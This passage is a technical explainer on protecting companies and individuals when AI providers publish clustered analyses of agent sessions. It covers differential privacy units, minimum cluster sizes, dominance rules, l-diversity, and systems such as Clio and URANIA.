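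The provider can limit the damage by capping how many sessions it uses from each company. A cap of five lowers the company's ε from 300 to 5. This protection is still weak, because the reader in the earlier test could detect the company up to 99.4% of the time. To lower each company's ε to 1, the provider would have to keep the cap and set ε = 0.2 per session, which requires more noise. The company's δ would then be 0.0000078.

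A cap also changes what a study measures. With a cap of five sessions per organisation, a sample covering 4,096 organisations contains at most 20,480 sessions. Larkmoor contributes no more of them than a firm whose only developer ran five sessions, so the results describe the typical customer rather than the typical session. This may be fine for a study of which tasks companies give to agents, but not for a study of how much work agents do.

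The cap has to cover everything the provider publishes. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of separate releases add up, so four studies with a company-level ε of 5 each have a combined ε of 20. Anthropic says it would reconsider the risk of combining studies if it ran several on one sample or followed users over time. A company that appears in every sample is already in a similar position to a user followed over time.

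### How official statistics protect employers

Statistical agencies faced this choice long before AI providers did. Employment data describes both workers and businesses, and US law protects both. Standard differential privacy doesn't capture requirements that cover several kinds of entity at once, according to Tumult Labs' *Customizing differential privacy to meet legal interpretations of privacy*. It summarises a 2017 paper by Haney and colleagues, one of whom co-founded Tumult Labs.

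Haney and colleagues based their privacy requirements on how agencies interpret the law, with a separate requirement for each kind of entity. A reader should not be able to tell whether a particular person is in the data. A reader may know that an employer exists, but should not be able to work out the size of its workforce to within a chosen percentage. The make-up of the workforce gets similar protection. On real Census Bureau data, their methods were often about as accurate as the bureau's existing ones and sometimes more accurate, though they did worse on some complex tables.

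Later researchers focused on the difference in size between employers. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and Pujol, 2023) gives the example of four shops with 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 employees, 1,020 in total. To hide any one shop completely, an agency would need to add noise on the scale of the largest shop, which could obscure the total. If it instead counted at most 10 employees per shop, the total would fall to 30.

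Seeman and colleagues propose a guarantee that weakens as a business gets larger, following a published formula. In one example, the privacy loss is one unit for every 50 employees or part of 50. A firm with 150 employees has a loss of three units, and Larkmoor would have a loss of 60 if its 3,000 developers were its only staff. Each business can use the formula to work out its own level of protection without anyone publishing its size.

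Their method splits a large record into k smaller ones and protects each piece. In the version of differential privacy they use, the privacy loss for the whole record grows with k², so a business split into 60 pieces would have 3,600 times the loss of a single piece. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) finds splitting inadequate when some records are orders of magnitude larger than others, and introduces methods whose privacy loss grows more slowly than a record's influence on the results.

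Webb and colleagues object that an agency would find it hard to justify giving some businesses strictly weaker protection than others. Their method protects a business's exact figures within a range around the true value, and the range grows with the square root of the business's size. It doesn't try to hide whether a business is in the data, because the existence of a business like Disneyland is public knowledge. With one of their example settings, a reader would have difficulty telling Disneyland's 36,000 employees from any number between about 35,810 and 36,190. For an ice-cream shop with three employees, the range would be about 1.5 to 5. A flat 10% range would give the shop 2.7 to 3.3, which is no protection, and would blur Disneyland's figure far more than necessary.

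AI providers can borrow only part of this work. Agencies can usually assume that a business's presence in the data is public, whereas some customers' contracts keep their use of a model confidential. The methods also protect numbers rather than text, so they could blur how many sessions an industry ran or how large a cluster is, but they wouldn't remove a mention of a settlement freeze from a cluster's description.

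The largest planned use of these ideas has stalled for policy reasons. The Census Bureau's *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* (2023) describes a plan to apply the method to the 2022 edition of its local business statistics. The bureau intended to add a second layer of noise, without a formal guarantee, that protected large establishments more when fewer businesses contributed to a figure. This would have helped a business that, like Larkmoor, supplies nearly all of a total.

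In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding noise to any statistics that the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes. The order makes coarser categories the preferred method and allows withholding figures as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had led to concerns about accuracy and trust, and that the agency is exploring alternatives for County Business Patterns. The order doesn't apply to AI providers, and its objection isn't to the mathematics behind the privacy guarantee. But it suggests that users of the data may reject a method that they think makes the results less accurate, however strong that guarantee is.

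### Matching the unit to the purpose and the readers

A provider can choose a unit by asking who will read the results, whom those readers could recognise, and whose secrets they might learn. The answer can differ even for the same sessions:

| Purpose | Readers | Whom to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Public research on consumer use | Anyone | Each person, after merging linked accounts |
| Public research that includes business use | Anyone, including former employees and suppliers | Each organisation and each person |
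| Public research on products built with the provider's models | Anyone, including the products' competitors | Each product's maker, each client organisation and each person |
| A report for Larkmoor on its own use | Larkmoor's managers | Each developer |
| An investigation of abuse | A small team at the provider | Users who aren't under suspicion |

Hiding Larkmoor's identity in the report for Larkmoor is pointless, but a developer there might not want a manager to know how often they ask the agent for help. In an abuse investigation, hiding 200 linked accounts as a single unit would defeat the purpose, so the protection has to come mainly from restricting who sees the results.

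The provider should use the same units for outside researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement as for a public release, because the agreement doesn't change which company the researchers could identify. If the researchers plan to publish the clusters, the public will eventually see them anyway.

To protect two units, such as accounts and organisations, the provider should set a minimum for each and withhold any cluster that falls below either. The Larkmoor cluster has 180 accounts but at most ten organisations, and a cluster of the contractor's sessions has six organisations but one account. Minimums of 50 accounts and 20 organisations would exclude both clusters. One organisation could still supply nearly all the sessions in a cluster that meets both minimums, so the provider also needs to limit the share of sessions that comes from any one organisation.

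With differential privacy, protecting organisations also gives the people in them some protection. Suppose the guarantee for adding or removing a whole organisation is ε = 1, with δ = 0. Removing one developer's sessions has the same effect as removing Larkmoor and then adding it back without that developer, so the developer's ε is at most 2. For the contractor, the same two steps apply to each of the six clients, so the limit rises to 12. The provider could lower it to 2 by including only the sessions the contractor ran for one client. It should choose that client in advance, so that one client's presence in the data doesn't affect which sessions it uses from another.

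## Setting the minimum cluster size

A promise that every cluster contains "at least 50" means little until the provider says what it counts:

| What the provider counts | What a minimum of 50 guarantees | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 50 runs of an agent | One developer ran all of them |
| Accounts | 50 logins or keys | All of them belong to Larkmoor |
| Deployments | 50 configured agents | Larkmoor's departments configured all of them |
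| Organisations | 50 organisations with at least one session each | One of them ran nearly all the sessions |

In a k-anonymous table of patients with one record each, a reader who knows that someone is in a group of 50 has a 1 in 50 chance of picking the right record. Requiring at least 50 organisations per cluster doesn't guarantee the same odds, because some organisations run more sessions than others. If Larkmoor ran 951 of a cluster's 1,000 sessions and 49 other organisations ran one each, a reader who guessed that any given session was Larkmoor's would be right 95% of the time.

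### The minimums that providers publish

OpenAI's minimum of 100 users applies to results from the data clean room in its study of ChatGPT use, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary by the United Nations University. A clean room lets researchers combine sensitive records but see only the totals. OpenAI used one to compare people's use of ChatGPT with their jobs and education. Because the minimum counts users rather than organisations, a group of 100 developers who all work at Larkmoor would meet it.

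OpenAI also publishes regular statistics on consumer use, called Signals. As of February 2026, OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* described the use of differential privacy to protect individuals and small groups, but gave no minimum count. For version 3.0, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) refer readers to a separate data dictionary, which may give one.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (August 2026) ranks business customers each month by how much text OpenAI's models generate per active user, then compares the top 10% with the middle 10%, overall and within industries. OpenAI can therefore count organisations, but the page gives no minimum number. If an industry had 80 customers, its top tenth would be eight companies. A ratio for eight companies reveals less than a description of their work, but a provider that published both would need a minimum for each.

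Tamkin and colleagues don't appear to give numbers for Clio's minimums, and neither does Anthropic in its appendix on the 2026 pilot. According to the appendix, Anthropic also withholds any overlap between two clusters that has too few users. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 chats as an example of a minimum, but that figure isn't from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) for the January 2026 edition of the Economic Index lists minimums of 200 conversations per country and 100 per region. Anthropic applies them when it adds outside data to the results, not when it produces the raw file, so they are probably meant to make comparisons between places reliable. The appendices to individual Economic Index reports may give other minimums. The data on API customers has no geographic breakdown, which makes it harder to identify a company by its location.

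None of these published numbers counts organisations. Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy came closest, because it dropped clusters with too few customers.

An exact minimum can reveal that a cluster contains someone else's sessions. Suppose the minimum is 50 sessions and a reader knows that 49 of their own would fall into a certain cluster. If the cluster appears, at least one session in it must be someone else's. Annamalai and colleagues relied on this in their attack.

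*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a method that adds random noise to each cluster's size and releases the cluster only if the noisy size is at least 50. The reported runs sorted 2,000 records into ten clusters. With ε = 1 for this step, a cluster of 50 records would be released 73% of the time and a cluster of 49 would be released 27% of the time, so a cluster's release wouldn't prove that it contained a fiftieth record. But the method protects single records, and this much noise couldn't hide a company with hundreds of them.

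### How large a company has to be to fill a cluster

Suppose each of Larkmoor's 3,000 developers runs 20 agent sessions a week, and two of the 20 use quayctl. That makes 6,000 quayctl sessions a week. Suppose also that the provider samples one week of traffic and that all the sampled quayctl sessions end up in one cluster that contains no other organisation's sessions.

A session stays out of the sample with probability 1 − s, where s is the sampling rate. If a developer ran m relevant sessions, all of them stay out with probability (1 − s)^m. For a company with D developers, the expected number of accounts in the sample is therefore

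accounts = D × (1 − (1 − s)^m)

A 1% sample would contain about 60 quayctl sessions from about 60 accounts, since 3,000 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 60. This meets a minimum of 50 accounts, even though every account belongs to Larkmoor. The number of accounts varies by chance, but it would reach 50 in about nine out of ten samples.

Raising the minimum to 500 would exclude this cluster. But a 10% sample would contain about 600 of the sessions, from about 570 accounts (3,000 × (1 − 0.9²)), so Larkmoor would still meet the higher minimum.

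The next table shows roughly how many developers a company with Larkmoor's habits would need to reach each minimum by itself:

| Sampling rate | Minimum of 50 accounts | Minimum of 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 10% | 260 | 2,600 |
| 100% | 50 | 500 |

Raising the minimum cluster size tenfold protects companies up to ten times as large, but sampling ten times as much traffic cancels nearly all of that protection. Anthropic's plan to raise its minimums would therefore help most if it kept sampling the same fraction of its traffic.

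A longer study has a similar effect to a larger sample. Over four weeks, each developer would run eight quayctl sessions, and a 1% sample would include about 232 Larkmoor accounts.

The sampling method matters even more for agents. In some of their analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled individual model outputs and then kept one transcript per conversation, which made long conversations more likely to appear. An agent can produce 100 outputs in one session. If the provider samples 1% of outputs, it has a 63% chance of including such a session, and its sample would contain about 2,600 of Larkmoor's 3,000 developers. A provider should use the sampling rate for sessions, not outputs, when it calculates how large a company its minimum can handle.

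Raising the minimum number of accounts also removes harmless clusters. A minimum of 500 would exclude a cluster of 300 developers at 300 unrelated companies but allow the 10% sample of Larkmoor's sessions. Setting a minimum number of organisations instead would keep the developers' cluster and exclude Larkmoor's.

### When everyone in a cluster shares the secret

Even a cluster with many equal contributors can expose all of them. Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues described this homogeneity problem for medical data in 2006. If a table contains 50 patients of the same age and postcode, and all 50 have cancer, a reader who knows that a neighbour is among them learns the diagnosis without identifying the neighbour's record.

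Their solution, called l-diversity, requires every group to contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive attribute. In the simplest version, a group only needs l different diagnoses. A stricter version uses entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread. If pᵢ is the share of the group with diagnosis i, then every group must satisfy

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ≥ log l

If 48 of the 50 patients have cancer, one has asthma and one has flu, the group passes the simple version with l = 3. The entropy version counts the group as having only about 1.2 diagnoses, so the group fails even with l = 2.

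Clusters are homogeneous by design, because the pipeline groups sessions that have something in common and then publishes what they share. If the nine licensed payment systems that must file the same end-of-day report contribute equally to a cluster called "Correct regulatory reports after the filing deadline", a reader learns that each of them has filed incorrect reports, even though none dominates the cluster.

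If the same nine companies were in a cluster about failed backups, they would be much safer, because thousands of other companies could have been in it. An organisation's protection therefore depends partly on how many organisations outside the cluster also fit the description.

A provider can apply l-diversity to facets that it reports for a cluster, such as whether the agent completed the task, but not to the description, since each cluster has only one. If a reader knows that Larkmoor is one of 30 payment companies in a cluster, and the provider reports that 100% of the sessions failed, the reader knows that Larkmoor's failed. Requiring several outcomes would prevent that conclusion, but the outcomes also have to differ in meaning. A reader would draw much the same conclusion from "failed" as from "abandoned".

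### When one organisation dominates

Statistical offices face the problem of unequal contributors whenever they publish a total for an industry with one very large firm. They commonly use two rules to decide whether a total is safe to publish. To apply these rules to a cluster, let x₁ be the number of sessions from the largest organisation, x₂ the number from the second largest, and so on, and let X be the total number of sessions.

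Under the (n,k)-dominance rule, the office withholds a total if the n largest contributors supply more than k per cent of it:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ > (k / 100) × X

Here k is a percentage and has nothing to do with k-anonymity or k-means.

The p% rule is based on what the second-largest contributor could work out. That firm knows its own figure, so it can subtract it from the total. What remains is the largest firm's figure plus those of all the smaller ones, X − x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + x₄ + …, so the smaller contributions are the only thing that stops the second firm from knowing x₁ exactly. The office withholds the total if they amount to less than p per cent of x₁:

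X − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

Suppose a cluster has 120 sessions from 12 organisations. One organisation ran 90, another ran 20, and ten ran one each. The cluster would pass a minimum of ten organisations.

The cluster fails the dominance rule with n = 2 and k = 85, because the two largest organisations ran 110 of the 120 sessions, or 92%. It also fails the p% rule with p = 15. The second-largest organisation can subtract its own 20 sessions from the total and work out that the largest ran at most 100. The true figure is 90, so this estimate is only 10 too high, less than the required 13.5 (15% of 90).

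A limit on the largest contributor alone can miss this problem. If three organisations ran 70, 27 and 3 of a cluster's 100 sessions, the cluster would pass a dominance rule with n = 1 and k = 75. But the second organisation could subtract its own 27 sessions from the total and infer that the first ran at most 73, which is close to the true 70, so the cluster fails the p% rule.

*Lightening the Load* (2025) uses a similar measure in studying how to prevent someone from working out which websites a person visits from the pattern of their encrypted traffic. It groups recordings of this traffic from different websites and measures each group's purity, the share that comes from its most common website. A perfectly balanced group of k websites has a purity of 1/k. For the 12 organisations in the example, the equivalent would be 8%, but the largest organisation's actual share is 75%.

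Another useful measure is the effective number of organisations. If sᵢ is each organisation's share of the sessions, then

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

Twelve equal contributors have an effective number of 12. The cluster split 90, 20 and ten singles has an effective number of 1 / (0.75² + 0.167² + 10 × 0.0083²) ≈ 1.7, so it is less diverse than a cluster with two equal contributors. Larkmoor's original cluster, in which it ran 248 of the 260 sessions, has an effective number of about 1.1.

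### Where rules for money fit text poorly

The dominance and p% rules protect a number, such as a firm's turnover. Larkmoor's session count may be sensitive, but the larger risk is what the cluster's description reveals about its work. Suppose 40 organisations contribute to a cluster, none with more than 10% of the sessions, but the model's description includes a settlement freeze that appears only in Larkmoor's summaries. The cluster passes both rules, but a former employee may still recognise the company.

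To guard against this, the provider can also count how many organisations' summaries mention each distinctive detail in a cluster's description. If a settlement freeze appears in only one organisation's summaries, the description should leave it out, however many other organisations are in the cluster.

The rules also assume that a reader can subtract their own contribution. Readers can't do this as precisely with text as with numbers, but a contributor can still rule itself out. If only two companies have a settlement freeze and one knows that its own sessions never mention the freeze, it can conclude that the description refers to the other.

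The rules are stricter than necessary for clusters in one respect. An official total for an industry covers a known set of firms, so a competitor usually knows which one is the largest, but readers of a cluster often don't know which organisations contributed to it. A provider shouldn't rely too much on readers not knowing, because some customers announce publicly that they use its models.

The right unit to measure is also less obvious. Offices that publish turnover add up money, while a provider could count sessions, tool calls or hours of agent work. Sessions are the best unit for limiting one organisation's share in a pipeline like Clio, because the model that describes each cluster reads a random sample of its session summaries. An organisation with 75% of a cluster's sessions supplies about 75% of the summaries the model reads, however short its sessions are.

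### Recovering what a provider withheld

Withholding a cluster may not hide its size. Suppose a provider reports that a parent category, "Deploy and operate software", contains 1,000 sessions in four clusters, and publishes three of them with 400, 250 and 230 sessions. A reader can subtract to find that the fourth has 120. To prevent this, statistical offices withhold a second figure. If the provider also withheld the size of the cluster with 230 sessions, a reader would know only that the two clusters had 350 sessions between them.

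A pooled category can have a similar effect. In the January 2026 Economic Index data, the shares within each cluster add up to 100%, and the "not_classified" category combines records that Anthropic filtered for privacy with ones it couldn't classify. A reader can see how large this category is, but not how much of it was filtered for privacy. The protection is weaker if almost everything in the category belongs to one organisation.

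A provider also has to remove unsafe clusters before a model names the parent categories. Otherwise, a detail from a removed cluster could reappear in the parent's description.

A provider can merge a small group with a similar one instead of withholding it. Anthropic (2026) did this for a chart in the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, merging occupations that had few survey respondents with others that had a similar level of exposure to AI. If the provider merged Larkmoor's 260-session cluster with 340 sessions from 60 other companies, Larkmoor's share would fall from 95% to 41%. About 21 of the 50 summaries given to the describing model would then come from Larkmoor. The provider must have the model write a new name and description from the merged sessions, because the old ones would still reflect mostly Larkmoor's work.

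Merging clusters can also expose an organisation that the minimum would have hidden. Suppose Larkmoor's sessions form two neighbouring clusters of 30 accounts each, and no account appears in both. Each is below a minimum of 50 accounts, but the merged cluster has 60 and would pass. A provider should therefore check every organisation's share after merging, even if the original clusters were too small to publish.

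Overlapping tables give readers more ways to work out a withheld figure by subtraction. If one table shows that 1,400 sessions involved stuck releases and another shows that 1,150 of them came from outside finance, readers can tell that 250 came from finance, even if the provider withheld that figure. The provider has to check all the tables together, including those it has already published from the same sample.

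When each release uses a new sample, random variation hides small changes but not large ones. Suppose a category grows from 900 sessions in May to 1,150 in June, the month Larkmoor announces that all its developers now use the provider's agent. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about √(900 + 1,150) ≈ 45. The increase of 250 is far larger, so a reader might reasonably attribute much of it to Larkmoor. The reader could not detect one developer's two sessions this way.

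More frequent releases also reveal timing. Earlier editions of the Economic Index used seven-day samples, but Anthropic now samples conversations every day and can report hourly patterns. The June edition shows that recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. An hourly chart of Larkmoor's cluster would probably peak shortly before 16:30, when the settlement freeze begins, and anyone who knew the company's schedule could recognise it. If a provider publishes results by hour, month or industry, each slice should meet the same minimums as a whole cluster.

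### A combined rule

A provider that publishes clusters of business sessions could start with these conditions:

- **Accounts:** at least 50, counting linked accounts once.
- **Organisations:** at least 20, counting each corporate group once and treating all unidentified commercial sessions as coming from one organisation.
- **Largest share:** no organisation supplies more than 20% of the sessions. The same limit applies to the maker of any product through which the sessions came.
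- **Details:** summaries from at least five organisations mention each distinctive detail in the description.
- **Outside candidates:** many organisations outside the cluster also fit the description.

These numbers are suggestions, and no published study appears to have tested them on business traffic. Each protects against a different failure, so a provider should choose them separately.

The account minimum protects individual people. It doesn't have to exceed the largest customer's number of accounts, because the conditions on organisations cover large companies. A provider can therefore keep the minimum fairly low and avoid losing harmless clusters.

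The minimum number of organisations has to allow for mistakes in the provider's records, such as counting a contractor once for each client. With a minimum of 20, a few such mistakes still leave more than ten real organisations. The minimum should be higher for sensitive subjects. Twenty possible organisations may be enough for a cluster about slow tests, but not for one about unannounced security breaches.

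The limit on the largest share depends on how the model writes descriptions. Suppose every session from one company mentions the same procedure and nobody else's does. The model is most likely to include the procedure if it appears in more than half of the 50 summaries it reads. In a large cluster, the chance of this depends on the company's share:

| Company's share of sessions | Average number of its summaries among the 50 | Chance that it supplies more than half |
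|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | Almost zero |
| 40% | 20 | 6% |
| 50% | 25 | 44% |

A limit of 40% may be too high, even if it looks safe for one cluster, because a release could contain hundreds. A limit of 20% leaves a wider safety margin, but a model may still pick out a detail that appears in only ten summaries, so the rule also requires checking details.

A 20% limit on each organisation's share of a cluster's sessions makes a separate p% rule unnecessary. The two largest organisations can supply at most 40% of the sessions, so the others supply at least 60%. With p = 15, the rule requires the others to supply only 15% as many sessions as the largest organisation, which is at most 3% of the total. Any limit up to about 46% would satisfy this rule automatically. The 20% limit also guarantees an effective number of at least five organisations.

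The five-organisation minimum for each detail is meant to exclude details shared only by one company and a few of its suppliers. Software can check whether a phrase appears in the summaries, but it may miss different wordings of the same procedure, so a model or a person should check for those.

Someone also has to judge how many outside organisations fit the description, since the provider's own data includes only its customers. Public registers can help when a description concerns a licensed activity. If most of the licence holders are in the cluster, the provider should withhold the cluster or make its description more general.

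Before choosing the numbers, the provider can try several versions of the rule on an earlier month's data to see how many clusters each would withhold. It should fix the numbers before looking at the clusters it intends to publish, so that nobody is tempted to relax the rule for an interesting result. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans* likewise sets its minimum of 50 before processing the protected records.

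Statistical offices often keep the value of p secret, because knowing it can help a reader narrow down a firm's figure. A provider has less reason for secrecy if the main risk comes from the text of the summaries. Publishing the minimums, what counts towards them, and the largest share of a cluster that one company can have would let customers judge whether the rule protects a company of their size.

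## Reducing what a cluster reveals, and what that costs

A provider can use a rule like this to decide which clusters to withhold. It can still publish some of them if it changes the pipeline so that their descriptions no longer point to one company. Each change has a drawback, usually a loss of accuracy or detail.

### Choosing and cleaning the sessions

The simplest change is to leave out business customers, as Anthropic did in its pilot. This removes every session that Larkmoor's developers run under the company's contract, but not those in which they open lm-ledger-core with personal accounts. It also makes it impossible to study how companies use agents. A compromise is to include only the customers that agree to take part, but they may not be typical, and with fewer of them, each makes up a larger share of its clusters.

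The provider can also remove internal names and file paths before a model reads the session. This is more predictable than telling the model to leave them out. When Annamalai and colleagues gave several models the same instructions and the same 100 medical chats, the patient's age remained in 2% of Gemma's summaries and 44% of Qwen's. But Gemma kept symptoms more often than Claude did, in 42% of summaries compared with 27%.

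The replacement text has to be general. If the software turned every "quayctl" into "TOOL_583", that code would occur only in Larkmoor's sessions and could pull them into one cluster. "Internal release tool" would be safer and would still give the model a description of the program. Removing names doesn't hide the settlement freeze, though. Software that removes too much would also delete public names such as kubectl, which researchers may want to study.

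Capping each organisation's sessions deals with dominance more directly. Suppose a cluster has 400 sessions, 300 from Larkmoor and 100 from 25 other companies that ran four each. To reduce Larkmoor's share from 75% to 20%, the provider would have to keep only 25 of Larkmoor's sessions, leaving 125 in the cluster. It should then run the clustering again, because the discarded sessions helped determine the cluster's centre.

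The smaller cluster understates how often developers ask agents to fix stuck releases. The provider could report uncapped totals for a broad category such as "Deploy and operate software" if Larkmoor's share of that category is small. A cap also doesn't protect companies that share a secret, such as those with the nine payment systems that have the same regulatory report.

### Balancing the summaries behind a description

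Instead of discarding sessions, the provider can limit how many of the 50 summaries given to the describing model come from one company. In the 400-session cluster, a random 50 would include about 37 from Larkmoor. If 60% of Larkmoor's summaries mention the settlement freeze and nobody else's do, the limit has this effect:

| Limit per company | Larkmoor summaries among the 50 | Summaries that mention the freeze |
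|---|---|---|
| None | 37–38 | 22–23 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |

With a limit of five, the other 45 summaries come from the other 25 companies, so the model should leave out a detail that appears in only three summaries. The model may still include the freeze as a contrast if none of the neighbouring summaries mention one. The provider should therefore check the description and apply the same limit to the neighbouring summaries.

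If each company can contribute at most five summaries, it takes at least ten companies to fill the sample. Larkmoor's original cluster had only 12 sessions from other customers, so the model would receive at most 17 summaries. The provider should withhold such a cluster rather than relax the limit.

The description also becomes a less accurate summary of the sessions. If most of Larkmoor's releases failed because of checksums and most of the others because of missing permissions, the description would be about permissions, even though most of the sessions weren't. Any statistics would still come mainly from Larkmoor, so a statement that 80% of the sessions failed would mostly reveal Larkmoor's failure rate. The provider should therefore calculate such figures from a capped sample too.

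### Using fixed categories or vaguer descriptions

Another option is to replace written descriptions with fixed categories, as OpenAI does, so that no text can mention a freeze. Anthropic recommends this method for measuring how common something is, with open-ended clusters to show what each category contains. It also warns that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will report one even where there is none, so the categories need to include an option such as "nothing notable".

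A combination of labels can still identify a company. Annamalai and colleagues point out that the large number of labels in OpenAI's system can make rare conversations easy to identify. Two classifiers with 333 labels each allow 110,889 combinations. The combination of "payment software" and "release blocked by failed check" might contain only Larkmoor's sessions, and Larkmoor has enough users to meet OpenAI's minimum.

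The main drawback of fixed categories is that someone has to choose them in advance. Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio to find uses and risks that nobody had anticipated, and these would probably end up under "other" in a fixed list.

A provider that keeps written descriptions can make them less specific. The earlier example of 20,000 companies, with its invented percentages, gives a rough idea of the effect:

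| Description | Companies it could fit |
|---|---|
| Fix staged releases of payment ledgers before a daily deadline | 600 |
| Fix staged releases of payment ledgers | 1,000 |
| Fix staged releases | 4,000 |

A former employee who read the last description would have little reason to think of Larkmoor, but a researcher studying finance would learn nothing from it. The provider also has to check what it publishes alongside the description. If a table gives the cluster's main industry as payments, the reader can again narrow the candidates to 1,000 companies.

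Human reviewers can make these edits, as they did in the pilot. Anthropic altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study. Those clusters contained 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations. Some of the changes concerned ways around Claude's safeguards, so the figures don't measure how many clusters threatened someone's privacy. Business clusters would probably need more editing, and reviewers would need to see how many organisations each cluster came from.

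### Restricting who sees the results

A provider can share clusters only with researchers it has vetted. This keeps the clusters from Larkmoor's competitors and former employees, at least until the researchers publish, but it also means fewer people can check the findings.

Anthropic (2026) describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive. The outside researchers couldn't read any Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on the public WildChat collection first. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, and such errors are hard to catch without reading the conversations.

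The provider can even restrict its own access. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google uses for data from people's devices. It runs in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer that even its operator can't inspect. Each device encrypts its data before uploading it, and a key service releases the key only to approved programs inside the sealed hardware. There, a model summarises each upload, another program combines the results and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the hardware. Outsiders can check a public log to see which programs have access.

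With this system, the provider's staff couldn't read Larkmoor's logs, although Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet prevent leaks through clues such as how long a program runs. The guarantee for the published totals covers a single upload, so it would be weak for a company with hundreds of uploads. Cheu and colleagues plan to support other privacy units and a minimum number of users. The drawback for a safety team is that nobody can open a session to investigate a strange result.

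### How URANIA works

URANIA replaces Clio's informal safeguards with differential privacy. Liu and colleagues describe these steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation in a sentence of up to 20 words, and an embedding model converts the sentence into numbers.
2. A private version of k-means uses noise to choose the cluster centres. The system assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
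3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those whose noisy size is below a minimum.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest totals.
5. Another model writes the cluster's name and description using only those keywords.

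The model in the last step is never given a conversation or a summary, so it can't copy from one. The noise limits how much any single conversation can affect the keywords the model receives. If an empty cluster passes the minimum by chance, the system gives it random keywords.

Each step that uses the data adds to the total ε. In the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, clustering used 2, and the keyword list, keyword counts and cluster sizes used 1 each, for a total of 5.

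For the Larkmoor cluster, the keywords might be "payments", "deployment" and "debugging", and the description might be "Debug and deploy payment software". The settlement freeze can appear in the description only if it is on the keyword list or the model happens to invent it.

The provider therefore has to be careful about where the list comes from. In one version, a model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation, and the system keeps those that enough conversations share. With five keywords per conversation, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula sets the cut-off at 55 conversations, and the noise can change a count by at most 55, so any keyword from more than 110 conversations is certain to be kept. If 60% of Larkmoor's 248 sessions produced the keyword "settlement freeze", its count would be about 149, and the system would keep it.

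A model then reduces several thousand keywords to about 200. This would probably remove the freeze from a broad study, but perhaps not from a study of payment software. Building the list from public text would be safer and seems to lose little coverage. At the same privacy setting, a list built from public chats covered 51% of the topics that the non-private system found, compared with 45–59% for lists that used the private data.

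### What URANIA loses and what it protects

Liu and colleagues tested URANIA on a public collection of chats and compared it with a simplified copy of Clio. Coverage fell sharply as the guarantee became stronger:

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No privacy guarantee | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to 300 at ε = 5. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the private clustering step, which found fewer useful centres. A better clustering method might therefore reduce the loss.

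When a model compared the two systems' descriptions of the same conversation, it rated URANIA's better 62–70% of the time. This isn't strong evidence of quality, because both systems' descriptions averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The copy of Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while URANIA put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", which protects privacy but isn't much use to a researcher.

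Liu and colleagues also tested whether the output reveals that one sensitive conversation was in a dataset of 100. Their detector scored 0.53 against URANIA and 0.58 against the copy of Clio, where chance is 0.5. The detector barely worked against either system, so these scores are little evidence of how well they would resist a better attack.

The test by Annamalai and colleagues is more informative. They ran their attack with planted conversations on a deliberately vulnerable version of URANIA, in which the keyword list consisted of the possible diseases. The table shows how often the attacker's confident answers were correct:

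| Models running the system | URANIA, ε = 25 | URANIA, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Llama | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

At ε = 25, the noise often put an unrelated disease into the description, so the attacker could no longer trust it. At ε = 50, this protection disappeared for Qwen. Annamalai and colleagues consider both values too high for real use and chose them to compare URANIA with Clio's auditor. A provider using ε = 5 would get much stronger protection but, on Liu and colleagues' figures, would lose most of the topics.

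All of this applies to single conversations, so even the strictest setting would guarantee almost nothing to a company with hundreds of them. Liu and colleagues list protecting all of a user's conversations as an open problem.

Google has since used URANIA on a much larger scale. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations and published results for the remaining 800 or so. They also had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to remove an object, and reported the answers only as percentages for each cluster.

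The guarantee still covers one conversation, but the total ε for the study's aggregate statistics is at most 0.04. Leaving δ aside, a company with 25 conversations would have an ε of 1 for those statistics, and one with 248 would have an ε of about 10. A very small ε can therefore protect a small company reasonably well, though not one like Larkmoor. But an ε that small also requires a lot of data, because the noise suited to ε = 0.04 changes a single count by up to about 115 in 99% of cases. That hardly matters in a study of millions but would ruin the count for a cluster of 260.

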